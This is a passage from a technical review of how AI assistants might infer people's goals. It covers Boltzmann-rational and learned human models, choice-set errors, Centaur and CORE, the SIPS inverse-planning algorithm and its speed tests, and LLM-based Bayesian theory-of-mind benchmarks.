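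A neural network is an imprecise planner. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm earned 98 per cent, while the learned versions earned about 87. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion suggests. Over all 12 kinds of people, the exact planner averaged only 72 per cent, because it earned about 9 per cent with two of the noisy kinds.

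They also compared how well each method recovered rewards with how well it predicted actions in new grids. These are the results for people who planned perfectly:

| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Learned planner with a near-perfect start | 89% | 64% |
| Learned planner without that start | 3% | 72% |

The method that best predicted the person's actions learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. Without the near-perfect start, the network could combine a strange way of planning with strange rewards, and this combination fitted the behaviour very well. The method predicted best for all 12 kinds of people, but earned about 3 per cent with each.

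A systematic mistake that the observer knows about can even make a goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with rewards on the far side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't show which one that is. An over-optimistic person risks heading for the reward they want.

### Options the person did not consider

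A human model also has to specify what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

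The Boltzmann rule makes this mistake because it divides by a sum over the available options. Suppose the shopper is equally likely to prefer flashy packets or good value, and the packet they prefer is worth 2 more to them than the other. With β = 1 and both packets in the sum, buying the flashy one raises the probability that they prefer flashy packets from 0.5 to 0.88. If the flashy packet is the only option in the sum, the rule predicts that they will buy it whichever they prefer, so the probability stays at 0.5.

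Freedman and colleagues sorted these errors by how the system's list of options overlaps with the person's real list, and by whether the person considered the best option on either list. They tested each combination 24 times on grids containing lava. In each test, a simulated person demonstrated the best route on their list, and the system inferred how they felt about lava and long routes. Regret is the reward lost compared with a system that knows the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

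| The system's list contains | Person considered the best option? | Average regret | Typical effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 | Too high |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 | Too low |
| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 | Too high |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.23 | Too low |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.06 | No clear direction |

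Most errors were mild, and the median regret was zero in every row. The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly because, if the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Regret is much higher in the last row, reaching 24.7 in one case. Here the person's choice can be the worst option on the system's list. In one example, the person knew only two bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the system's list was shorter and had less lava, so the system inferred that the person liked lava and longer routes, when in fact they wanted to avoid both.

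They suggest giving the system a long list of options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But a long list is not always safe, as the peanut example in the fourth row shows. The shopper noticed only one packet, so their choice is still the worst on the robot's list. Software users are often in this position. Someone who renames a variable by hand in 40 files may not know that the editor can do it for them, and an assistant that assumes they know this may infer that they want to check each file.

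In a fifth grid, a small, natural bias was also enough to produce a regret of 0.67. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might when told that a square is "the goal", while the system also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. All the people in the study were simulated, and the lists in the main experiment were random, so the results do not show how often each error occurs in practice.

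When a person chooses something that isn't on the system's list, the mistake in the list is easy to detect. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the system then fall back on a safe default.

### Centaur

Researchers can train a model of human behaviour on a large record of human choices instead of writing one by hand. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They converted 160 psychology experiments, including gambling, memory and planning tasks, into text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment.

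Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with hand-written models designed for particular experiments. Centaur predicted choices better in all but one experiment. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to people's actual choices was 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the hand-written models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training.

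Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option gambling task. On the three-option task, the hand-written model did only slightly better than chance, while Centaur did about as well as it had on familiar tasks. Centaur also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had kept all logical reasoning out of the training data.

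These experiments test how well models predict people's choices, and most give participants a goal, such as winning as many points as possible. An assistant has to do the reverse and infer people's goals from their choices.

### What the critics found

Several groups doubt that Centaur uses the task description the way a person would. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated this description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the hand-written models when it had no task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when it had no record of earlier choices. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate.

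Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested three changes to the text of the four tasks where Centaur had done best. With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the hand-written models on all four. It also beat them on all four when the instructions said to answer J every time, although a system that followed those instructions would have answered J every time. With everything removed except the choices, it beat them on two. Centaur did best with the original text, so it makes some use of the task. Removing only the instructions is also a weak test, because the remaining text still reported the points won after each choice, and a reader could work out much of the task from that.

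A news report in Science (2025) describes complaints from other critics that Centaur recalls more digits and responds faster than any person could. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that accurate prediction would not be an explanation even if these faults were fixed. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar point, calling Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

An assistant's designer doesn't need a theory of cognition, but the shortcut is a more practical problem. An assistant can use Bayes' rule to learn about a person's goal only if its model predicts different behaviour for different goals. If the model predicts nearly the same choices whatever the task, every goal gets nearly the same likelihood and the posterior barely moves from the prior.

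### Newer models of human choice

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues extended the dataset to 208,000 people and nearly 26 million responses. They found that training language models to be assistants made them slightly worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The effect size grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of the Qwen models, even as the models without this training improved. Telling a model the participant's age, nationality and other details hardly helped it predict that individual.

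A designer who wants a language model to supply the likelihoods in a hybrid system may therefore do better with an untuned model, or one trained on human choices, than with one tuned to be an assistant. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, predicted people's behaviour better than its untuned base model in experiments that were not in its training data. But an assistant that is worse at predicting people's mistakes may still be better at understanding their requests.

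Size seems to matter less than the data. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 14 billion parameters also improved when trained on Psych-101. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) presents CORE, a much smaller model built from established principles of memory and learning. It stores the difference between what it predicted and what happened, and forgets at a rate that depends on the context. With about 100,000 times fewer parameters, CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Some of this advantage may come from the training data, since CORE learned from a larger dataset than the one Centaur was originally trained on.

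Binz and Schulz used CORE to simulate the original experiments, and it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects. It did best on exploration and simple learning, and worst on language and social judgement, where people draw on knowledge from outside the laboratory. Requests to an assistant also depend heavily on such knowledge.

### Fit against separation

CORE is far easier to inspect than Centaur, but the quantities inside it are learning rates and memory spans. Neither model represents what the person wants, as distinct from how they go about getting it.

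Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A good predictor learns that such students finish late, but a useful assistant must also infer that the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. An explicit model can represent this only if its designer has included that kind of misjudgement. If the designer included only impatience, the system might infer that the student enjoys working late into the night, and acting on that inference could create more work for the student.

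A learned predictor fits behaviour better than an explicit model but does not distinguish people's goals from their errors, which the explicit model separates by assumption. Examples with known goals help a learned model make this distinction. Games and experiments provide such examples, but they are harder to obtain for everyday requests because people may be unable to say exactly what they wanted.

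### Habits inside a planner

Some researchers combine the two approaches. Lerner (2024) proposes a modest version in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, which keeps the Boltzmann rule but lets β vary. The system learns how reliable people are in each situation, so it treats a bad move in a confusing situation as weaker evidence of what the person wants than the same move in an easy one. The model still treats mistakes as random, so it cannot represent someone who consistently makes the wrong choice.

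A fuller mixture multiplies a learned habit by the planner's preference for good actions:

P(a | s, g) ∝ h(a | s) × exp(−β Q(s, a))

Here h is the learned probability that the person takes action a in situation s, whatever their goal, and the other factor comes from the Boltzmann rule. Suppose the walker in the two-goal example starts left 90 per cent of the time out of habit. With β = 1, a left step raises the probability of A to only 0.64, instead of 0.88. A right step, which goes against the habit, raises the probability of B to 0.97.

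Mixtures can fail when the learned part is wrong. Carroll and colleagues also put their imitation network inside a planner, which used it to predict what the other cook would do. The planner did well when it had an exact model of its partner, but when it used a network trained on different players, it got stuck in loops, repeating actions that would have worked only if the partner had moved as predicted. The assistant that learned by practising with the same network coped better. Their study did not compare several human models inside one assistant, but later work in Minecraft compared eight.

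Researchers can also use a learned model to find faults in an explicit one, without including it in the final system. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, using an experiment in which people chose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They started with a rule generated by a language model, which was that people count the positive ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that in those cases people had sided with a better expert against the majority. A new rule that weighed both considerations fitted the data about as well as Centaur. On a measure where lower is better, the new rule scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the first rule 181.7. The experiment was small and the choices were simple, but it shows that a readable model can fit as well as a learned one.

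The habit term in a mixture still needs an interpretation. Someone who starts left 90 per cent of the time may do so out of habit, or because they usually want A. The system should discount a left step as evidence that they want A in the first case, and raise its prior on A in the second. To distinguish habit from preference, it needs to see what the person does on some occasions when it knows they want B.

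## Speed and accuracy of hand-written inverse planners

An assistant has to update its posterior over the person's goals while the person is still working, so even an accurate human model is of little use if each update takes minutes. Most of that time is spent planning for each candidate goal. Researchers have found several ways to reduce this planning and have timed them in small worlds whose rules they wrote by hand.

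### Plan recognition with an ordinary planner

Planning researchers call the problem plan recognition, and one well-known method reuses software written for making plans. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) gave a planner the world's rules, a list of goals and a record of some of the person's actions. A goal counts as an explanation if one of the best plans for it includes those actions.

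*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010) added probabilities. For each goal, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that fits the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and the Boltzmann rule turns the two costs into a likelihood. In the earlier two-goal example, the trip to A has a cost of 3 if it starts left and 5 if it starts right, so a left step has a likelihood of 0.88, as before. The method needs only two planner runs per goal. It assumes that each action has one definite effect, and that both the person and the observer know the full starting state.

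*Domain independent goal recognition* notes two restrictions in this line of work. Someone has to supply a small set of possible goals, and the method never restores a goal it has eliminated. The second restriction is a problem when people backtrack.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reduces computation by assuming that people plan only a limited distance ahead. In its model, a person searches for a route to the goal but gives up after examining a certain number of states. This limit varies at random and averaged 38 states in the tests. The person then follows a partial plan towards a promising state found in the search, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

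Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) runs this model in reverse with a particle filter. Each particle pairs a possible goal with a possible plan.

1. The program draws a set of particles from the goal prior. Most of the tests used ten per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, the program uses each particle's plan to predict the new state. It calls the planner only for particles whose plans don't cover this step.
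3. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the predicted state.
4. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, it resamples.
5. It may then rejuvenate the particles by proposing a new goal or a new plan for some of them.

The second step accounts for most of the saving. An observer that assumes perfect planning has to solve the whole problem for every goal before the person moves, while SIPS extends a few short plans as the person acts.

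The third step penalizes wrong predictions heavily. In the mazes, the program assumed an error in the observed position with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A particle that predicts a position one square off is therefore weighted about 3,000 times less than one that predicts correctly. In the two-goal example, a step in the wrong direction counted against a goal by a factor of only 7.39. SIPS can therefore become confident after a few moves, but it can also discard the right goal because the plan paired with it took a slightly different route.

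Rejuvenation is meant to repair this by proposing changes to particles. One kind of proposal reintroduces goals that now seem close to the current state. The other keeps the goal, finds roughly where the particle's plan diverged from the observations, and replans from there. The program accepts or rejects each proposal by a rule that keeps the posterior correct in the long run.

### Tests in four worlds

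The 2020 tests used four worlds of very different sizes. Taxi, in which a taxi carries a passenger across a grid, has 125 states. Doors, Keys & Gems and the small version of Block Words each have about 100,000 states. The first is a maze in which each key opens one door, and the second has five listed words. Intrusion Detection, in which an attacker carries out one of 20 sets of attacks on up to ten servers, has about 10³⁰ states.

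Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and a version of plan recognition. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning worked out a Boltzmann policy for each goal in advance, then computed the posterior exactly. Plan recognition planned from scratch for every goal at every step. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the actions were visible, and the average time per step. A range in the plan recognition results means that they differed between optimal and suboptimal behaviour.

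| World (goals) | SIPS | Inverse RL | Plan recognition | SIPS, seconds | Inverse RL, seconds | Plan recognition, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67% | 92% | 100% | 2.6 | 0.16 | 7–8 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3) | 74% | 33% | 83–100% | 0.86 | 154 | 3 |
| Block Words (5) | 91% | 56% | 100% | 4.2 | 64 | 26–39 |
| Intrusion Detection (20) | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 | 330–374 |

The Intrusion Detection results are encouraging. They show that an enormous number of states is not an obstacle in itself, because the planner examines only the states near its current plans.

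The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks. Inverse reinforcement learning scored 33 and 5 per cent, the same as guessing among three and 20 goals, because its advance calculation had not converged after 250,000 updates. The researchers also ran a version that saw the test paths beforehand and planned only for the states on them. A real assistant could not see the paths in advance, but this version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four worlds at the same point. The plain version's failures in the larger worlds were therefore mainly due to the amount of computation it needed. SIPS still gave the true goal a higher probability in three of the four worlds, which matters for an assistant that acts only when it is confident.

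Plan recognition was the most accurate method at this stage, but it took 2 to 12 times as long per step as SIPS. The gap was widest with 20 goals. A designer with few goals and time to spare might therefore prefer plan recognition, the older method.

SIPS has the clearest advantage over plan recognition and inverse reinforcement learning when the agent's plan fails. In one maze, the agent uses its only key on the first of two doors that guard the blue gem, and can no longer reach the gem. SIPS infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. Plan recognition assumes that a plan to every goal still exists, so it defaults to giving all three gems the same probability, and inverse reinforcement learning favours the red gem. In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths through these mazes, four optimal and six suboptimal or failed. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51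 with those of the version of inverse reinforcement learning that was given the paths in advance.

However, the accuracy and timing figures in the table come from runs without rejuvenation, which the researchers found hard to tune and sometimes slow. They also say SIPS needs rejuvenation for badly suboptimal and failed plans. The tests therefore don't show how fast SIPS is in the situations where it most improves on the alternatives.

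### How fast is it?

Zhi-Xuan's research statement gives a speed of 10 to 75 actions per second on a single processor, and describes SIPS as 100 to 1,000 times faster than inverse reinforcement learning. The 2020 speeds were much lower, from one action every 28 seconds to slightly more than one per second. Software changes may explain the difference, since the 2020 version ran the rules of each world through an interpreter, and Zhi-Xuan has since written a compiler for them and changed the planner.

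The speed-up also varies between worlds. By average time per step, SIPS was about 180 times faster in Doors, Keys & Gems, 38 times faster in Intrusion Detection and 15 times faster in Block Words, but 16 times slower in Taxi. The figure of 1,000 matches the ratio of start-up times in Doors, Keys & Gems, which were 3.3 seconds for SIPS and 3,326 for its rival. The number of states examined is a fairer measure than time, because the two programs ran on different computers and in different programming languages (Julia for SIPS, Python for its rival). SIPS examined 7 times fewer states in Taxi, 19 times fewer in Intrusion Detection, and 100 to 120 times fewer in the other two worlds.

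### Testing a planner on its own assumptions

The suboptimal paths in these tests came from the same planning model that SIPS assumes, with the same settings. Reviewers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, objected to this in their published reviews of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020). One called the evaluation circular, and another pointed out that a real observer would not know which planning algorithm a person uses.

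The researchers responded by testing SIPS on agents that broke its assumptions, including five people. It ranked the person's goal first 79 per cent of the time in Doors, Keys & Gems and 73 per cent in Block Words. Guessing would score 33 and 20 per cent. On simulated agents that matched the model, it scored 73 and 87 per cent. One reviewer slightly raised their score because of the human data.

SIPS did worst, and scored 43 per cent, on block-stacking agents that judged their progress only by counting how many parts of the goal remained. It scored 37 per cent when it assumed the same crude measure, so the low scores were mostly due to these agents behaving almost at random. The human results are more informative, but they come from only five volunteers at one university.

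### What more goals cost

Exact inference has to plan for every goal at every step. If G is the number of goals, B the most search iterations the planner may use at each step, and T the number of steps, then:

cost of exact inference = G × B × T

With 800 goals, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, this is 1.6 million iterations.

The open-ended version of SIPS avoids planning for every goal by proposing a few likely ones after each action. The program then has to replay the earlier actions to score how well each new goal explains them. At step 5, for example, each new goal needs five rounds of planning. With ten proposals per step, the replays take 10 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 210,000 iterations. Updating the ten goals kept from earlier adds at most 20,000. The total is about 230,000, a seventh of what exact inference requires.

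This total doesn't depend on the number of possible goals, but it grows with the square of the number of steps:

| Steps | Exact inference over 800 goals | Ten proposals per step, with full replay |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 million | 0.23 million |
| 200 | 16 million | 20 million |
| 2,000 | 160 million | 2 billion |

With full replay, sampling loses its advantage after about 157 steps. In practice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that the time grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, because the program often proposes the same goal more than once and can reuse its earlier calculations. A variant that forgets old observations could guarantee this growth rate. A session with a software assistant can last thousands of steps, so the planner would probably need one of these shortcuts. Forgetting could make it less accurate, though, if an early action was the best clue to the goal.

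### The Block Words study

The 2024 study compared the open-ended version with people. One hundred participants in the United States watched someone stack lettered blocks and guessed the word being spelled. They had no list to choose from and knew only that it was an English word of three to eight letters. Each person saw eight of the 16 scenarios, so 50 people judged each one. The animation paused at set points so that participants could add guesses or delete old ones. The bonus for a correct guess shrank as the number of guesses grew, which discouraged participants from listing every word they could think of.

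Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divided the scenarios into four types:

- In the simplest, the builder stacked the letters more or less in order, so completing the partial word was enough.
- In others, some completions made no sense given the earlier moves. When the builder put *m* on top of *f*, for example, "make" and "fake" became less likely than "take".
- Garden-path scenarios began with moves that seemed to spell one word but only cleared the way for another.
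- The rest used long or uncommon words, such as "banish" and "chump".

The researchers treated each person's guesses as equally likely and averaged the resulting distributions across people. They then measured how much this average overlapped with each model's posterior, dividing the area the two distributions shared by the total area they covered. If people are split evenly between "make" and "take" and a model puts all its probability on "take", the overlap is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. They preferred this measure to correlation, which can be high just because both distributions give hundreds of words zero probability.

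On this measure, open-ended SIPS scored 0.33 to 0.36 and exact inference scored 0.31. Exact inference considered every word the blocks could spell, between 145 and 807 per scenario. The word-completion model alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. The guesses of two random halves of the participants overlapped by 0.44, so no model came very close to the human guesses.

SIPS's small lead over exact inference calls for some caution, because the researchers chose the models' settings to maximize overlap with these same guesses, and SIPS had extra settings that exact inference lacked. They also excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participant had never updated their guesses or had only added new ones.

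The pattern of errors is better evidence. In one scenario, the early moves misleadingly suggested "atom" and "custom". At the eighth step, participants and the two-particle version of SIPS still gave these words high probabilities. Versions with more particles were less likely to make this error because they tried more new words after every move. Where some completions made no sense, people and SIPS were both considerably more accurate than the completion model alone, which suggests that people consider whether a word explains the earlier moves.

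### Accuracy and running time

Some of the features that made SIPS resemble people are not useful to an assistant. With two particles, the program can consider at most two words at once after resampling, so it cannot represent uncertainty among ten. The study's timings, measured on a laptop, show how adding particles affects running time. The last column gives the standard deviation of the probability assigned to the true word across repeated runs on the same scenario.

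| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion model alone, 2 guesses | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |
| SIPS, 2 particles | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| SIPS, 20 particles | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| SIPS, 50 particles | 0.95 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| SIPS, 20 particles, more careful planner | 2.14 | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
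| Exact inference, more careful planner | 37.95 | 0.186 | 0 |

All the probabilities are low, partly because they average over early steps when hundreds of words were still possible. Extra particles hardly change the average, but they make a single run much more reliable. Zhi-Xuan's research statement gives a figure of 0.08 seconds per action, which comes from the two-particle version. That is too optimistic for an assistant that has to rely on its probabilities, because an assistant normally does only one run. With 20 particles, SIPS still handles about two actions per second.

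The sampled version was slightly more accurate than the exact calculation it approximates. If the prior and the human model were exactly right, no approximation could be more accurate on average than the true posterior. The sampled version may have done better because the completion model happens to favour the kinds of words the designers chose for the scenarios. Using a more careful planner improved accuracy more than adding particles did.

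Inverse planning raised the average score surprisingly little. The completion model scored 0.145 in under a millisecond, and SIPS with two particles took 200 times as long to score 0.177. Most of the benefit came in scenarios where the obvious completion was wrong. An assistant that acted on its first plausible guess would also do the most harm in those scenarios.

### When the true goal is never proposed

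The word "chump" shows how the open-ended method can fail. The builder's moves made "jump" and "hump" seem likely, and most people did not think of "chump" until the last step. SIPS with two particles mostly did not propose it until then either. Exact inference assigned it substantial probability two steps earlier, even though the word was uncommon under its prior, because it included every word from the start.

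As a rough estimate, suppose each proposal from the completion model has a 1 per cent chance of being the true word. With ten proposals at each of 12 steps, the word has a 70 per cent chance of coming up at least once. With two proposals per step, the chance is 21 per cent. If each proposal has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the true word, ten proposals per step find it 11 per cent of the time.

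The program corrects for rare proposals by dividing a new goal's weight by the probability of proposing it. Software such as *SMCP3* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, can automate such corrections, but they apply only to goals the program has proposed. If a word has a 1 per cent chance of being proposed, its weight is multiplied by 100 in the runs that propose it and is zero in the others, so the method can be right on average but badly wrong in a particular session.

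The posterior doesn't show when a candidate is missing, because the program always makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose exact inference would give "chump" 0.6, "jump" 0.3 and "hump" 0.1. Without "chump", the program reports 0.75 for "jump". If "jump" is the only candidate left, it gets a probability of 1 however badly it explains the moves. An assistant that asks questions only when its posterior is spread out would then act without asking.

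Checking the likelihoods before dividing by the total would help. If even the best candidate makes the person's last few moves very improbable, the true goal may be missing, and the assistant could stop and ask. The check is imperfect, since a person who makes a mistake also produces improbable moves. It would also miss a wrong goal that explains the behaviour well. For example, someone may be renaming files to match their lawyer's numbering scheme, while the assistant's only candidate goal is putting them in date order. If the two schemes agree for the first 30 files, the check would not reveal the assistant's mistake during that time.

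Better proposals reduce the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the full completion model with a cruder one that extended a random tower of blocks, ignoring which tower the person had just worked on. On its own, the crude model gave the true word an average probability of about 0.07. Inverse planning raised this to 0.16 with five or more particles, but only to 0.115 with two. Filtering can therefore partly compensate for weak proposals, as long as they include the right goal.

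Another remedy is to add random guesses. *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) tracks a moving agent from noisy measurements of its position. After resampling, it places some of the particles at random positions so that the filter covers more of the space. This is reasonable when a goal is a place on a map, because a random point has a fair chance of being near the true one. It would not work when the goal is a word, because there are nearly 12 million strings of five letters, and a string that differs from the right word by one letter is usually not a word.

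A neural network could also learn to make the proposals. *Neural Bayesian goal inference for symbolic planning domains* (2021), a master's thesis at MIT, compared SIPS with neural networks trained to infer goals directly. SIPS was more accurate early in a sequence and when the test problems differed more from the training problems. The thesis suggests combining the two, with the network proposing goals and SIPS checking them. A language model could propose a much wider range of goals than a letter-completion model or a network trained on one world.

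### Inferring the past from a single scene

All these methods rely on observing the person's actions, but an assistant often arrives partway through a task. It may open a half-edited spreadsheet with no record of who changed what. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for inferring both the goal and the earlier actions from one snapshot.

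The likelihood of a snapshot, given a goal, is a sum over all the paths the person might have taken through the observed state. Each path is weighted in proportion to how rational it is for that goal. The calculation also divides each path's weight by its length, because the snapshot could have come from any point along the path.

An earlier method simulated complete journeys from possible starting points and threw away those that missed the observed state. Almost all missed, so it used more than 300,000 samples per goal on a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed state instead. They simulate the rest of the journey forwards, then trace the past backwards one step at a time, favouring earlier states from which a rational person would have moved to the current one, and use a weight to correct for this preference. They took the idea from computer graphics, where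 programs trace rays of light backwards from the camera because few rays from a lamp reach it.

The new method used only ten samples per goal. In the block-stacking test, someone leaves the room partway through spelling a word with blocks, and the program has to infer the word and which blocks the person had touched. The earlier method often found no valid path for these scenes, even with 1,000 samples. Across the grid, key and block scenes, the new method's answers also correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 people.

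Ten-sample estimates were less accurate in the harder worlds. Compared with a 1,000-sample estimate, they misplaced 3 to 5 per cent of the probability on the simple grid, 11 to 16 per cent in mazes with keys, and 36 per cent with the blocks. A system that acts on its confidence would need more samples in the harder worlds. The method reduces the computation needed for each goal, but it still has to calculate a likelihood for every goal. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sampling the goals too could remove this limit.

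### Rules that someone has to write

SIPS needs a description of its world in PDDL, a planning language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects. To stack one block on another, for example, the person must be holding the first block, and nothing may be on top of the second. Afterwards, the first block is on the second and the person's hand is empty. The standard block world needs only four actions, and a planner can search ahead quickly because the rules state exactly what each one does.

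Besides the rules, the designers supplied ways to estimate the distance to a goal. In the 2020 tests, they used straight grid distance for the mazes and a more general estimate for the other worlds. In the open-ended version, the completion model first checks the tower the person has just extended, then the blocks they may be trying to uncover. This works well for block-stacking but would not transfer to tasks like editing spreadsheets. The 800 goals are also all towers of letters, which the same four actions can build, and tables of word frequencies supply a ready-made prior.

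A NeurIPS reviewer noted that all the planning assumes a perfect model of the world. The tests with mismatched agents changed how the simulated person planned, but kept the system's rules about the world correct. If the system has a rule wrong, such as not knowing that a program saves automatically, it will misjudge the effort required by every plan that involves saving. Skalse and Abate's theorems show that such errors can be disastrous when inferring general reward functions, though limiting the inference to a short list of goals gives some protection.

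The test worlds were also predictable, and the simulated people could see everything in them. Random events and hidden information make planning harder, and the speed figures cover neither. Zhi-Xuan and collaborators have since extended SIPS to infer beliefs as well as goals without fully solving the problem of planning with hidden information, which is much harder in the worst case.

Moving to ordinary software would mean writing rules for websites that have thousands of possible actions and change without notice. Zhi-Xuan's 2025 proposal schedules a prototype of its planning language for the Web in the first year, a browser extension in the second, and automated modelling of websites in the third, so people would have to write the first sets of rules by hand. The proposal also schedules a paper on open-ended goal inference that works across different kinds of worlds.

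## Benchmark tests of systems that combine Bayesian inference with language models

A language model already contains a lot of general knowledge about what people do with fridges, diaries and spreadsheets, so a designer can draw on it instead of writing a world's rules by hand. Several groups have built hybrid systems in which a language model supplies parts of the Bayesian calculation.

Researchers mostly test these systems on theory-of-mind benchmarks, which are sets of questions about what characters in a story or video believe or want. MMToM-QA is the most relevant here, because half of its 600 questions are about goals. Each question describes someone searching a simulated flat and offers two answers, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question in which Karen opens and closes the fridge, then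 opens and closes a microwave containing a salmon, a condiment bottle and a bag of chips. The two options are that she is looking for chips or for a remote control. The remote control is correct, because someone who wanted the chips would probably have taken them.

People get 82.5 per cent of the questions right from the text alone and 93.0 per cent when they also see the video. Other benchmarks focus more on beliefs. ToMi and BigToM use short stories about who saw what, Hi-ToM has questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, and MuMA-ToM has questions about what several characters want and what they think the others want.

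### Likelihoods from a language model

In two early hybrids, BIP-ALM and LIMP, the designer fixes the variables and how they influence one another, and the question supplies the hypotheses. At each step, a language model estimates the likelihood of the person's action under each hypothesis, given what the person believes at that point. The program multiplies each hypothesis's estimates across steps and picks the answer with the larger product.

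The language model thus replaces the planner and the Boltzmann rule. Developers don't have to write the rules of a kitchen, but they also don't have an explicit model of the human. CLIPS, an inverse-planning assistant, instead keeps a planner for actions and uses a language model only for speech. BIP-ALM and LIMP are also narrow. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that both assume every goal is to find an object and every belief is about where in the home it is.

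BIP-ALM used small language models, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, trained further on simulated households. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* describes a way to use much larger ones without retraining them. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and compared its probabilities before and after. They then applied the same change to Llama 3.1 405B:

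adjusted probability ∝ large model × (small model after training / small model before training)

If the large model gives "open the basket" a probability of 0.2, and training raised the small model's probability for that action from 0.1 to 0.3, the program triples the large model's probability to 0.6. It then rescales the probabilities of all the actions so that they sum to 1.

With text and video, this system answered 81.3 per cent of MMToM-QA questions correctly, compared with 76.7 per cent for the best version of BIP-ALM. The system still scored about 80 per cent when the researchers moved the scenes to settings such as a medieval castle or outer space.

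With the same Bayesian calculation but unadjusted likelihoods, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 69 per cent overall. On one type of goal question, where the search has changed what the person believes, it scored 21 per cent, far worse than guessing. Karen's question appears to be of this type. Adjusting the likelihoods raised the score on these questions to about 76 per cent. A large model and a correct application of Bayes' rule were not enough on these questions, because the unadjusted likelihoods consistently favoured the wrong answer.

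### Hypotheses and likelihoods

In LAIP (LLM-augmented inverse planning), the language model also proposes the hypotheses. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* tests LAIP on a variant of the food-truck problem. A person can at first see only that the Chinese restaurant is open. They walk through two more rooms, see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, and go back to eat at the Chinese one, even though a Mexican restaurant is also open. The sensible inference is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

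GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, and every method received the same set. LAIP then prompted the model to reason about what the person would do under each hypothesis and assign probabilities to the possible moves. Ordinary code applied Bayes' rule after each move. In a second version of the story, the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, which suggests weak or inconsistent preferences. Three of the 20 hypotheses fit that behaviour.

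| Method, all with GPT-4o | Probability of the right preference (Japanese closed) | Probability of the three fitting hypotheses (Japanese open) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal starting probabilities | 5% | 15% |
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
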